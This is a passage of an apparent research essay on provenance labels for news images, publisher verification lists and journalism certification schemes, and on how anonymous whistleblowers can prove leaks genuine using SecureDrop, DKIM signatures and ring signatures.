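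Readers also seem to think the labels cover more than they do. *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System* (Forstner, Lysova and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 202 people in Britain and the United States picked articles to read. One group saw no labels. The others saw either a C2PA label or one of two versions of a new label that gave every picture an A on a letter-grade scale. All three labels raised trust in the chosen article, but none significantly raised trust in the picture, even though the labels described only the picture. Of the people who saw labels, 44% took them as a rating of the article's trustworthiness. Very few opened the explanation.

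### Honest pictures with incomplete records

Labels can also hurt honest material when they report a problem with its history. For *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues asked 595 people in the United States and Britain to rate nine images and videos in an imitation Twitter feed. Participants rated the posts first without provenance information, then again with an icon that opened each file's history. About half the participants saw some histories marked "incomplete", meaning that someone had edited the file with software that doesn't support C2PA, or "invalid", meaning that someone had tampered with the record.

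On a five-point scale, trust in honest media fell by 0.53 and perceived accuracy by 0.45 when the media was marked "incomplete", a mark an activist might get for trimming a video in an old editing program. When honest media was marked "invalid", trust fell by 1.14 and perceived accuracy by 1.24. The researchers attached these marks to particular posts, so the exact numbers may partly reflect the posts they chose.

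Provenance information did help people spot deceptive composites, which are pictures made by combining two or more others. It lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9 points, bringing it closer to the truth. People also trusted posts with an ordinary, complete history 0.08 points more when other posts in the feed had flawed histories, a small sign that readers compare posts with one another. But every post in the second round had an icon of some kind, so the experiment can't show how people treat a file with no credential.

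Trattner and colleagues ask whether a label should turn red when all the underlying metadata is missing. Feng and colleagues' results suggest it should not, at least while so many legitimate files lose their metadata by accident.

### Labels on AI images can help everything else

Labels that mark only AI-generated content should have the opposite effect and increase trust in unlabelled content. If half of fake pictures are labelled and no genuine ones are, then by the formula the odds that an unlabelled picture is genuine double, and an 80% chance rises to 89%.

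Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, ran an experiment with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw 12 posts, six with authentic photographs and six with pictures made or altered with AI, and judged whether the events shown had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI pictures carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

Both labels made the pictures that carried them seem less authentic, by about 0.27 standard deviations. Unlabelled pictures seemed more authentic by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. This gain was statistically significant for authentic photographs but not for unlabelled AI pictures, though the experiment was too small to show whether the two gains differed.

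The gain is also much smaller than the formula would give. Readers who knew the proportions, and had no other clue, should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled picture was authentic from 50% to 67%. Perceived authenticity rose by only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison is rough because the participants didn't know the proportions and could examine the pictures, but it suggests that people adjust only a little for missing labels and that 29% underestimates how much they would trust unsigned pictures.

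*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents in total. In both experiments, when only some AI images in a set of political news posts were labelled, people thought the unlabelled content was more authentic. The labels also made respondents less likely to believe and share posts whose claims were true.

Labelling AI-generated images can help people who attach a real, unlabelled photograph to a false story without helping those who attach one to a true story. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge news posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. When AI labels were in use, participants were more likely to believe false claims next to human-made images, most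 of which had no label, but their belief in true claims next to human-made images didn't change.

Both kinds of AI image lost credibility. People rejected more of the false claims next to them, but they also believed fewer of the true ones. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false. The researchers concluded that people were using the label as a shortcut for judging whether the claim was true, although it describes only how the image was made.

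How people respond to a label also depends on the setting. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and presented them as the work of either a person or an AI. Presenting profiles as AI-written lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI writing. People may likewise pay little attention to a missing credential until they routinely see signed and unsigned files side by side.

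### A direct measurement of the loss

Higher trust in labelled items does not prove lower trust in unlabelled ones. Trattner and colleagues found half a point more trust in outlets with the full panel, but trust in the outlets without labels may not have changed. Most people who rated an unlabelled outlet in that experiment also rated a labelled one, so there was no large comparison group who saw no labels. Forstner and colleagues measured article trust by asking whether participants trusted the chosen article most among the four on offer, so a higher score could mean more trust in that article or less in the others.

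To measure what unmarked content loses when other content is marked, researchers need to show the same unmarked items to two groups, one that also sees marked items and one that sees no marks. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) did this in *The Implied Truth Effect*, using fact-checkers' verdicts instead of provenance. They showed 1,568 social media users 16 true and 16 false political headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps. A second saw "FALSE" stamped in red on three-quarters of the false headlines. A third also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true ones. The researchers told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines and explained what the stamps meant.

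| Headlines without a stamp | No stamps in use | Only false headlines stamped | True and false headlines stamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: would consider sharing | 40–41% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| False: would consider sharing | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |

When only false headlines were stamped, people were more willing to share the unstamped ones, much as unlabelled pictures benefited in the AI experiments. When true headlines could also be stamped, people were less willing to share unstamped headlines than if there had been no stamps at all. For unstamped true headlines, willingness to share fell by about five percentage points, although the headlines were the same.

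The formula doesn't predict this loss. With three-quarters of both true and false headlines stamped, c and f are equal, so the odds for an unstamped headline should stay the same. Pennycook and colleagues' Bayesian model also predicted no change. The researchers suggest that something besides accuracy affects what people share. Perhaps people worry about how they will look to friends if a story turns out to be false. If so, an unsigned video could lose some of its audience even among people who believe it.

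This experiment comes closest of these to the harm that C2PA and the IPTC describe, but it didn't test Content Credentials. A "TRUE" stamp marks the story as accurate, whereas a credential shows only where the file came from. Forstner and colleagues found that many readers confuse the two, so a similar loss seems plausible. It would probably be smaller at first, because the stamps were large and participants had just read what they meant, whereas a Content Credentials icon is small and unfamiliar.

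The result also points to a problem with a popular remedy for the side effects of AI labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that platforms could add a "Human-made" or "Verified" label so that people stop assuming everything unlabelled is authentic. That might well work, but honest people who couldn't get the new label would probably lose some credibility. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between reducing belief in false headlines and undermining belief in true ones.

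### Whether platforms rank unsigned posts lower

A lower ranking could do more damage than readers' doubts, because people can't judge a post they never see. The IPTC lists no ranking penalties among platforms' uses of credentials, although a platform wouldn't have to announce one. LinkedIn displays an icon, TikTok automatically labels uploads whose credentials record that AI made them, and YouTube can show that a video was "created with a camera".

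The IPTC promotes credentials to platforms as a moderation aid, saying they help staff distinguish verified publishers from content of unknown origin. A small outlet without a credential would fall into the second group along with anonymous spammers and could face more scrutiny even if the platform never changed its ranking.

Unsigned posts could also lose reach without any rule against them. Pennycook and colleagues point out that ranking algorithms respond to what users view, like and comment on, and sharing puts a post in front of more people directly. If users avoided unsigned posts, the algorithm would show those posts to fewer people. Forstner and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would. Participants repeatedly chose from four recommended articles, two with labels and two without, and the labels didn't significantly affect their choices. But with only 202 participants,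 the experiment could easily have missed a small preference that a ranking system acting on millions of choices might detect.

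## Lists of verified news publishers and the smaller outlets

A news organisation that doesn't want platforms to treat its files as "content of unknown origin" can apply to join the IPTC's Verified News Publishers List, which holds the certificates of publishers whose identity the IPTC has confirmed. At first the list mattered mainly to people who used the IPTC's own checking tool. It matters more now that publishers add their names through identity assertions, because CAWG has made it one of the standard ways to recognise the publisher behind an assertion. The IPTC says every compliant checker must support the list.

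### How a publisher joins

The IPTC breaks the process into twelve steps. For a newspaper, they come down to six.

1. The newspaper fills in an online form. The IPTC requires the name of a registered legal entity and two declarations: that the organisation produces journalism about current events, and that news makes up at least 5% of its weekly articles, images or minutes of audio and video.
2. An "authorised officer" applies on its behalf. Unless the IPTC already has a delegate on file for the organisation, this must be a member of its legally recognised governing body, or someone that body has authorised, with documents to prove it.
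3. The IPTC issues a credential that lasts one year and names the officer. In the first phase, this could be just an email from the IPTC's managing director.
4. The newspaper generates a key pair and gets a certificate, normally from one of five approved authorities: DigiCert, D-Trust, GlobalSign, SSL.com and Trufo. The authority runs its own check that the organisation is real and "registered in a supported jurisdiction", and that the person asking acts for it.
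5. The IPTC adds the certificate to the list if its details match the credential.
6. The newspaper signs its pictures and videos, and a reader's checking software looks for the certificate on the list.

Under the IPTC's current certificate policy, updated on 2 November (IPTC, 2026), a newspaper may get the certificate before the credential. The credential has to be valid only on the day the IPTC adds the certificate to its list. The certificate stays on the list even after it expires, so that readers can still check old files. No two organisations on the list may use the same common name, so an impostor couldn't join under the BBC's name.

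### Identity, not quality

When the IPTC (2024) launched the list, it stressed that it made no claim about the truth or trustworthiness of listed publishers' content. It also promised not to revoke certificates for editorial reasons.

The IPTC (2024) says it can revoke a credential for reasons including false details in the application, use of the publisher's key by anyone else, and a request from the publisher. The publisher usually gets 30 days to fix a problem that can be fixed, but the IPTC can act at once in "safety-critical" cases. After revoking a credential, the IPTC asks the certificate authority to revoke the certificate too. The authority can also revoke a certificate under its own policies, so the promise about editorial reasons covers only the IPTC's own decisions.

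This neutrality helps a critical newspaper, because a government can't get the paper removed from the list by complaining about its reporting. But the state broadcaster of an authoritarian country also has a legal registration, officers with papers and a budget. If the IPTC approved its application and a certificate authority supported its jurisdiction, it would get the same mark as the BBC, while journalists who had fled that country might get nothing. Many readers would probably take the mark as a sign of quality, as participants did with the picture labels in the experiments described earlier.

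### What it costs, and who is on the list

The IPTC estimates that a certificate for identity assertions costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, but most of the expense is in building signing into the newsroom's production system. The publisher has to sign every size of every picture that its website generates and configure its servers not to strip the credentials. In July 2026, the IPTC knew of only one commercial product, Trufo's, with built-in support for its recommended way of signing. A small outlet that publishes through an ordinary hosted website may not control the settings it would need to change.

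The IPTC has also limited who can join. Its December 2024 credential policy states that applications are "not currently 'open'" and that the IPTC processes them according to internal priorities. These include how easy it is to prove the applicant's identity, which "may be easier for IPTC members", and whether the first phase already serves the applicant's market. By July 2026, the IPTC was inviting any news publisher to start the process with an online form, subject to IPTC approval. The November 2026 certificate policy still describes the requirements as "potentially restrictive", which is meant to keep the number of eligible organisations manageable during the early roll-out.

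The IPTC names eight publishers on the list, from six countries, and adds that more are in the process of joining.

| Country | Publishers named | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | WDR, Deutsche Welle | Public broadcasters |
| France | Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions | News agency and public broadcaster |
| United Kingdom | BBC | Public broadcaster |
| Canada | CBC/Radio-Canada | Public broadcaster |
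| Ireland | RTÉ | Public broadcaster |
| Norway | NTB | News agency |

The smallest publisher on the IPTC's list is probably NTB, a national news agency. The list includes no local newspapers, independent websites, or publishers from Africa, Asia or Latin America. This doesn't show that the IPTC turned small outlets away, since large organisations usually adopt expensive technology first. Outlets that aren't on the list have also lost little so far. According to the IPTC, France Télévisions was the first news provider in the world to sign its daily news routinely, so readers have had few chances to get used to signed news.

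### A three-person outlet in exile

*Harbour News* is an invented outlet whose editor, reporter and web developer fled an authoritarian state and are waiting in an EU country for decisions on their asylum claims. They publish under pseudonyms to protect relatives at home. Registering a company in their own country would mean dealing with the government they fled. They could perhaps register one where they live, but in many countries the public register lists a company's directors and address, and their home country's intelligence service can read it.

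*Harbour News* cannot fill in the first required field on the IPTC's form, the name of a registered legal entity. It has not spent any money at that point, so a free certificate wouldn't help.

Suppose a sympathetic lawyer sets up a company for the team and serves as its only director. The IPTC's rules allow the lawyer to authorise the editor to apply, but the editor then has to prove her identity and employment to the IPTC, and the certificate authority has to confirm that she acts for the company. The lawyer could instead apply and keep the team's names out of the process, if he or she is willing to be the public face of a publication that a hostile government wants to close. But the certificate would normally include the company's legal name, and *Harbour News* would attach the certificate to every picture it signs, so anyone could look up the company and ask about the lawyer's clients.

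Cost becomes the main obstacle only after that. Three people would have to pay for the certificate and the signing service, and the developer would have to keep both working.

*Harbour News* could instead give its pictures to a larger publisher to sign under the larger publisher's name, much as newspapers publish information from confidential sources under their own names. The pictures would then carry a recognised signature, but the larger publisher would get the credit and the software would still not recognise *Harbour News*.

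### The Journalism Trust Initiative

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders started the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), a standard for how newsrooms work that about 130 experts developed in 2019. According to JTI's *FAQ*, an outlet assesses itself against 130 criteria, on matters such as ownership, corrections and editorial independence, and publishes the answers in a transparency report. It can then hire an independent auditor, who decides whether to certify it for two years. Neither JTI nor the auditor rates individual stories or political views.

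JTI has reached far more outlets than the IPTC's list. In May 2024, *The Journalism Trust Initiative is rewarding transparent and trustworthy news* (2024) put the number at 1,700 media companies in 85 countries, up from 300 in 30 countries a year earlier. JTI now counts more than 2,600 in 135 countries, but that includes outlets that have only begun to assess themselves. Just over 900 have published a transparency report, and only some of those have gone on to an audit.

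The outlet pays for the audit, and the price depends heavily on the outlet's size. The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) *Call for applications* offers grants of €1,500 to €5,000 per outlet, depending on the auditor's quote. These amounts give a rough idea of the cost in the EU. Outlets also pay a membership fee to use the self-assessment tool, according to the Alliance for Audited Media, which carries out JTI audits.

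In return, a participating outlet may become easier to find. The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) reports that Microsoft's search engine Bing, the digital newsstand Cafeyn, a European Broadcasting Union news service and a fact-checking app have built JTI into their algorithms, and that some donors consider certification when choosing which media to fund. The size of the advantage in search results is unclear. Most large platforms apparently don't offer one, since Reporters Without Borders and over 190 outlets have asked them to do so in a joint letter, described in the JTI's *RSF and over 190 media outlets worldwide urge tech giants*.

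*Harbour News* would get further with JTI, which accepts outlets of any size from anywhere, has a glossary entry for one-person newsrooms, and doesn't require outlets to disclose details that would endanger their staff or sources. Its lack of a legal entity might still be a problem, because the glossary describes a media outlet as part of one. That lack would also make it ineligible for the EU grants, which are only for legally registered organisations.

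JTI could also harm outlets that stay outside it. Its FAQ suggests that platforms could use its data to boost verified media while "cutting off traffic to anonymous disinformation mills". An algorithm that looks for hidden owners and missing certification would have trouble telling one of these mills from *Harbour News*.

### Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act

Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act lets news providers submit a declaration about themselves to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If a platform then plans to suspend or restrict a provider's content for breaking the platform's own rules, it must first give reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. It must also give priority to the provider's complaints.

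The platform can still remove the content after hearing the reply. These rights don't apply when the platform acts against illegal content or to meet certain duties under other EU laws, such as protecting children and reducing systemic risks.

To qualify, a provider declares that it

- is a media service provider;
- publishes its legal name, contact details and owners;
- is editorially independent of governments, political parties and bodies that foreign states control or finance;
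- answers to a media regulator in an EU country, or follows a widely recognised system of self-regulation there, such as a press council;
- doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) recommend a simple form with checkboxes. A provider may attach evidence, but the platform shouldn't reject a declaration for lacking it, or because the platform dislikes the provider's content. The Commission also recommends a CAPTCHA to keep bots from filing declarations, though CAPTCHAs may no longer stop many bots.

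The platform decides whether to accept the declaration. If it has reasonable doubt about the outlet's claim of oversight, it must ask the relevant regulator or self-regulatory body. This could be a problem for a critical outlet in an EU country whose government controls the media regulator, although the outlet could rely on an independent press council instead, if there is one. If the platform rejects the declaration, the outlet can go to mediation or out-of-court dispute settlement.

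JTI presents its certificate as a way to get these protections. An outlet still has to file the declaration, but the certificate could help it show that it follows a recognised system of self-regulation.

The law is more flexible than the IPTC about legal form. It covers any "natural or legal person" who provides a media service professionally, and the Commission confirms that this includes freelancers. The *Harbour News* editor could therefore make a declaration without registering a company. The platform wouldn't publish the legal name she gives it, but she would have to declare that she complies with Article 6, which requires media providers to make their legal names and owners easily accessible to readers. Without a company, she would have to put her own name on her website.

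### Check marks on social platforms

A check mark beside an account name is much more visible to ordinary readers than a certificate. In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, stopped giving notable accounts free check marks and offered the marks to paying subscribers, which made them weaker evidence of who ran an account.

Bluesky, a smaller rival, introduced check marks in April 2025. It gives them to accounts it considers authentic and notable, and also lets selected organisations, called trusted verifiers, give them to others. *The New York Times*, for example, could verify its own journalists. A press freedom group could vouch for *Harbour News* without publishing anyone's legal name, but only if Bluesky had chosen the group as a verifier.

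Bluesky users can also use a web domain as their account name. If *Harbour News* did this, readers could see that the same people control the account and the website. Nobody would have to approve the account or check a passport. But an impostor could register a similar-looking domain, so this mostly helps readers who already know the site's address.

| Route | Who decides | What the outlet gains | Main obstacle for *Harbour News* |
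|---|---|---|---|
| IPTC list | The IPTC and a certificate authority | Checking software recognises its name | No registered legal entity |
| JTI certification | An independent auditor | Possible preference on Bing and a few other services, and with some donors | The audit fee, and perhaps the missing legal entity |
| Article 18 declaration | The platform, which consults a regulator or press council if in doubt | Reasons and usually 24 hours to reply before a removal | It must publish legal names |
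| Bluesky check mark | Bluesky or a trusted verifier | A visible mark on its account | It must be notable or known to a verifier |
| Domain as account name | Nobody beyond the domain's owner | A visible link between account and website | Readers must know the right domain |

### What lists do for outlets that get on them

The main defence of publisher lists is that impostors already exploit the names of news organisations. The IPTC says its certificates will protect "established news organisations" from them. A copycat can't produce the real publisher's signature, so a platform or a careful reader can tell a genuine video from a fake with the same logo. The protection is weaker if readers don't check, because a copycat can publish without a signature. Platforms would strengthen it by checking signatures themselves.

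Small outlets could benefit at least as much as well-known ones. Most people would recognize the BBC's website, but a reader abroad who comes across a community newspaper from northern Namibia has no easy way to tell whether it is real. The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) reports that one such paper, the *Caprivi Vision*, recently obtained JTI certification, as did Publika, an outlet in Georgia that works in what JTI calls a challenging media environment. These cases show that an outlet doesn't have to be famous to pass an audit, but they are not evidence that certification brought either one more readers.

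Lists that protect verified publishers from impersonation may put unlisted outlets at greater risk of it. If forgers can no longer pass as listed publishers, they may impersonate unlisted ones instead.

### Attempts to lower the barrier

Donors to the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) pay for workshops and mentoring for smaller newsrooms, and twenty outlets in the Western Balkans and Türkiye recently completed one of JTI's fast-track programmes. Direct help with audit fees is scarcer. According to JTI, the EU-funded programme planned up to six grants.

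The Content Authenticity Initiative publishes free, open-source signing tools, and the IPTC offers a public guide to getting a certificate and signing with it. The IPTC's *Media Provenance* states that any publisher can receive a certificate but that members get extra guidance and support. An outlet that builds its own signing tool from the free code must still get it through C2PA's conformance programme or use someone else's approved product.

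Publishers could split the cost of a certificate by sharing one, but the IPTC doesn't allow it. A listed publisher may use its certificate only for its own content, and a certificate that a software vendor uses to sign for several organisations isn't eligible. The IPTC says that listing such a certificate would make every customer of that vendor a verified news publisher. The rule is sensible, because one careless vendor could let in many fake newspapers.

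Small outlets could share signing software and technical staff while each kept its own certificate. The IPTC's policy also allows some certificates that publishers obtain by other routes, which might reduce the price. But each outlet would still need an IPTC credential, which requires a legal entity. It would help *Harbour News* more if a few trusted press freedom groups could confirm an outlet's identity privately, so that its certificate could show only its public name. Those groups would hold the real names of people in danger and would need to protect those names from hackers and courts.

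## Proving that an anonymous leak is genuine

A press freedom group can vouch for an exiled newsroom only if it knows who works there. Many whistleblowers want to stay anonymous even to the journalist they contact, and forgers can exploit this. In January 2026, a Reddit user who claimed to be an engineer at a food delivery company wrote that the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and hid better-paid orders from those who would accept anything. The post received 86,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. When Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, asked for evidence, the user sent a photograph of an Uber Eats badge and, the next day, an 18-page "confidential" report full of charts and formulas.

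The report fooled Newton at first. But the user wouldn't put him in touch with any colleagues, and Google's Gemini found a watermark in the photograph showing that Google's AI had made or edited most or all of it. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user left.

Newton writes that such a report would once have seemed credible largely because it took so long to put together. AI can now produce one in minutes. This hurts real whistleblowers, who also use new accounts, hide their names and hesitate to send more documents.

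### Which proofs need a name

A whistleblower may need to show that a file is unaltered, that it comes from inside an institution, and that she is in a position to know about it. She doesn't have to publish her name to prove any of these, but some proofs reveal more about her than others.

Showing that nobody has altered a file reveals the least. Proofmode, a set of tools for authenticating media, can generate a private key and a self-signed certificate on the phone itself, according to Guardian Project's *Proofmode and C2PA*. If a source signs a recording this way, a journalist can confirm that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show what happened before the recording was signed, though, so the Reddit hoaxer could have signed his fake report too.

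The best evidence that a document came from an institution is the institution's own signature, and many emails already carry one. Under an anti-spam standard called DKIM, the server that sends a message signs it with a key belonging to the company's domain. *KeyForge*, a paper by Specter, Park and Green, points out that anyone who obtains the email can then prove to others that it is authentic. The paper treats this as a danger, because it makes stolen emails more useful for blackmail, and proposes signatures that other people could forge later. That would protect victims of hacking, but it would also remove one of the few proofs that a leaker can offer without saying anything about herself. But checking a DKIM signature requires the original message, which normally includes the recipient's address, so a source who hands over her own copy may identify herself to the journalist.

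Showing that an anonymous source was in a position to know requires information about her as well as the file. She can withhold her name, but she has to place herself in some group, such as the company's staff or its board, and this rules out everyone outside the group as the source.

The IPTC quotes Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly of Getty Images, as saying, "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity," because nobody can prove where truly anonymous content came from. But a digitally signed company email carries the same proof of origin whoever leaks it. Reinitz is right that the source can't be completely anonymous, though her risk depends on the size of her anonymity set, the group of people who could have leaked the email.

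As with any signature, none of these proofs shows that the contents are true.

### The newsroom route

Reinitz's own workaround is the intermediary described earlier, a newsroom that knows the source and signs for her. A whistleblower can also hide her name from the newsroom by using SecureDrop, a free submission system from the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Over 60 major news organisations use it, including *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and ProPublica, according to the Tor Project's *SecureDrop*. The source connects through Tor, a network that hides where she is connecting from, and journalists open her files on a computer with no internet connection. She gets a codename that lets them link new submissions to her earlier ones, so she can build a record of reliability without giving her name.

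When a newsroom doesn't know who a source is, it has to check the material. Journalists can compare it with documents they already have, look for a second source and show it to people who know the institution. A former ride-hailing engineer told Newton that companies describe experiments in narrow, focused documents and don't write down sinister plans. These checks take time, and forgers can waste that time by sending worthless leaks.

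When the newspaper publishes a picture or recording, the IPTC recommends "clean slate stamping". The newspaper strips out all the C2PA data and adds a new manifest that contains only its own identity assertion and the details it is willing to vouch for. The IPTC describes this as a temporary measure until more tools handle redaction properly. Readers can then confirm that the newspaper published the file and that nobody has altered it since, but they have to trust the newspaper about everything before that. As with redaction, an invisible watermark could still lead someone to a stored copy of the old manifest.

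A source still needs a newsroom that is willing to help. Sixty newsrooms is a small number, and even free software needs staff to run it and to check what arrives. A nurse with evidence about a small-town clinic may find that only the local paper is interested, and that it doesn't have SecureDrop. *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025) describes the Freedom of the Press Foundation's work to make the system easier for newsrooms to install and use. The foundation was also still developing end-to-end encryption between sources and journalists.

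### Seizures and subpoenas

When journalists know a source's name, the source depends on their ability to keep it secret. This has become harder in the United States since April 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi reversed a policy that had protected journalists from having to testify or give up records in leak investigations. On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of the *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson and took her phone, two laptops and other equipment, as the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports in *Washington Post reporter's home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026). They were investigating a government contractor whom they had arrested six days earlier. A judge barred the government from searching the devices and later ruled that the court would search them itself. He noted that most of Natanson's work product was unrelated information from confidential sources,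 so the seizure had endangered sources who had nothing to do with the case.

Large newspapers can afford to fight subpoenas, but a small outlet without a rich partner might have to give in. Durkin Richer and Tucker (2026) report in *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say* that the department sent grand jury subpoenas to reporters at *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* and then withdrew them. The freelancer Matthew Cole received a subpoena for his testimony and two years of notes after he co-wrote a *New York Times* article about a failed Navy SEAL mission. The *Times* is paying for his defence. Cole wrote that independent journalists "have few resources to fight the government" (quoted in the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation*).

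Private citizens can demand sources' names too. *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* (Stern, 2026) describes the case of Catherine Herridge, who refused to tell a scientist suing the FBI and the Justice Department who her sources were for a 2017 Fox News story. A judge fined Herridge $800 a day for contempt. The fines are on hold while she asks the Supreme Court to hear her case, and if it declines, she could eventually go to prison. Stern works for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, so he is an advocate in this dispute, but the case does illustrate an advantage of SecureDrop, since a court can't make a journalist reveal a name she never knew.

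Investigators can also seek a journalist's records from phone and internet companies. The Justice Department demanded Cole's call records from AT&T in November 2025, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation*. Prosecutors in a leak investigation also asked LinkedIn for an 18-month log of whom certain journalists had messaged, and a judge ordered LinkedIn not to tell the journalists, according to Yemi's *Reagan judge delivers stinging rebuke over Trump DOJ’s secret records grab*. A federal appeals court blocked that search in November 2026, Tameez (2026) reports in *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists’ records*. A source who used SecureDrop from the start would appear in neither kind of record, but one who first messaged the reporter on LinkedIn might.

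### How a ring signature works

A newsroom is easier to fool if it doesn't know a source's name. Knowing the name lets it confirm her job, but it may then have to reveal the name. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) proposes ring signatures as a solution. In its example, Bob, a cabinet minister, wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. An ordinary signature would identify him, and an unsigned message could come from anyone. A ring signature proves that some member of the cabinet signed the message without showing which one.

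Every minister must already have a public key. Anyone can use a minister's public key to turn a number x into another number y, but turning y back into x requires that minister's private key. Bob signs as follows.

1. He computes a hash of his message and uses it as the key for an ordinary encryption method, E. Anyone with the message can do the same.
2. He picks a random starting number, v.
3. For each of the other ministers, he picks a random x and computes the matching y with that minister's public key.
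4. He sets up a chain. It starts with v, combines it with the first minister's y, encrypts the result, combines that with the next minister's y, encrypts again, and continues through the whole cabinet. The chain has to end at v, where it began, which is why it is called a ring. Every y except Bob's is already fixed, so only one value for his y will close the ring. He finds it by working forwards from the start and backwards from the end until the two meet at his place.
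5. He uses his private key to turn his y into an x.
6. He publishes the message, the list of public keys, v and all the x values.

With three ministers and Bob second, the ring closes if

E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v))) = v

where ⊕ combines two strings of bits in a way that a second application undoes. If D is the decryption that reverses E, Bob's missing value is

y₂ = E(y₁ ⊕ v) ⊕ D(y₃ ⊕ D(v))

To check the signature, the journalist computes each y from its x, follows the chain and confirms that it returns to v. Only someone with one of the private keys could have closed the ring. But Bob's x looks just as random as the others, and any minister could have produced the same set of numbers with the same probability. Even an investigator with unlimited computing power can only guess who signed, with a 1 in r chance of being right for a ring of r people. Someone who breaks the ministers' keys years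 later will be able to forge new ring signatures but still won't be able to tell who made the old one.

The other ministers don't have to agree or even know. This makes the method usable for leaks, but it also lets Bob put his colleagues under suspicion without asking them. In an older method called a group signature, the members cooperate and a manager can identify the signer, so it wouldn't protect Bob if the prime minister controlled the manager.

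Rivest and colleagues also describe a version in which Bob can later prove that he was the signer, perhaps after the prime minister has left office. He generates the other ministers' x values from a secret seed, which he reveals when he wants to identify himself. The drawback is that his anonymity then depends on nobody having enough computing power to find the seed.

*Crypto-Book* (2014) combines ring signatures with submission to a newsroom. It describes Crypto-Drop, an addition to SecureDrop that lets a source sign a document anonymously as a member of a chosen group before submitting it. The journalist can then check the signature without learning the source's name.

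### From twelve suspects to three

Suppose a hospital has twelve directors, each with a public key, and one of them leaks a memo about concealed deaths with a ring signature that names all twelve. The journalist learns that a director sent it and has a 1 in 12 chance of guessing which. The hospital can narrow the suspects to three, because its records show that only nine people opened the memo, and six of those were assistants or IT staff.

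| What the investigator uses | Possible senders | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The ring signature alone | 12 | 8% |
| The access records alone | 9 | 11% |
| Both | 3 | 33% |

The signature works as designed, but the source's employer can rule out the nine directors who never saw the memo. By proving that she is a director, the source has also cleared the six non-directors who could have leaked it, so she would have been safer from her employer without the signature.

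She could have built the ring from the nine people who opened the memo, if they all had public keys and she knew who they were. The signature would then prove that she had access to the memo but not that she was senior, and proof of access may be all the journalist needs. Further leaks are dangerous even with a good ring. If she leaks a second memo and only one of the three directors opened both, the hospital can identify her as soon as it suspects that the leaks share a source.

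The percentages are also accurate only if everyone is equally likely to be the source. A director who complained about the deaths at the last board meeting will be the first suspect, whatever the percentages are.

### What C2PA certificates prevent

Christian Paquin's draft *C2PA Signer Privacy* describes a whistleblower who records incriminating conversations on his phone and signs the audio with an identity credential from his employer. The whistleblower wants listeners to know where he works, without anyone, including his employer, being able to trace the recording to him.

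Certificates under the C2PA standard make it very difficult for a whistleblower to prove that a leak is genuine and stay anonymous. If he signs with an ordinary certificate from his employer, the employer can look up whose it is. If he makes his own certificate, it hides his name but can't show where he works. Using a new certificate for every recording, as Pixel 10 phones do for photographs, wouldn't help either, because the employer would issue them all and know who received each one.

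Paquin calls his zero-knowledge design, described earlier, very promising. With it, the whistleblower could be anyone who holds a certificate from the company's certificate authority. But the recording itself can still narrow the list of suspects. If four people were in the room, the employer has at most four suspects.

### Tools for proving where someone works

Ring signatures are hard to use mainly because few people have public keys linked to their real names. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* identifies the cryptocurrency Monero as the only real use of the method so far. A newer tool, Nostringer, makes ring signatures from people's existing keys on Nostr, a decentralised social network. But Nostr appears to have only a few thousand users, so a whistleblower's colleagues probably aren't among them.

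Other tools use records that employees already have. StealthNote works with organisations that give their staff Google accounts. As Aztec Network explains in *StealthNote the decentralized private Glassdoor of Web3*, Google signs a login token containing the user's email address, and the user proves that the address belongs to a company's domain without revealing the rest of the address.

Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) has built three checks with Psst, an organisation that works with whistleblowers. The first, described in ASML's *Identity verification and collective safety with Psst*, uses a server to confirm that a user is connecting from their employer's network, and disguises the destination to hide the visit from that network. The second uses a browser extension to produce evidence that the user's LinkedIn account lists a verified work email, without collecting the user's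 name. In the third, the user sends a unique code, disguised as a grocery list, from a work email account, and a server checks the code and the company's DKIM signature.

| Tool | What it proves | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nostringer | The signer holds one of the listed Nostr keys | No formal security audit; the servers can see who posts and reads |
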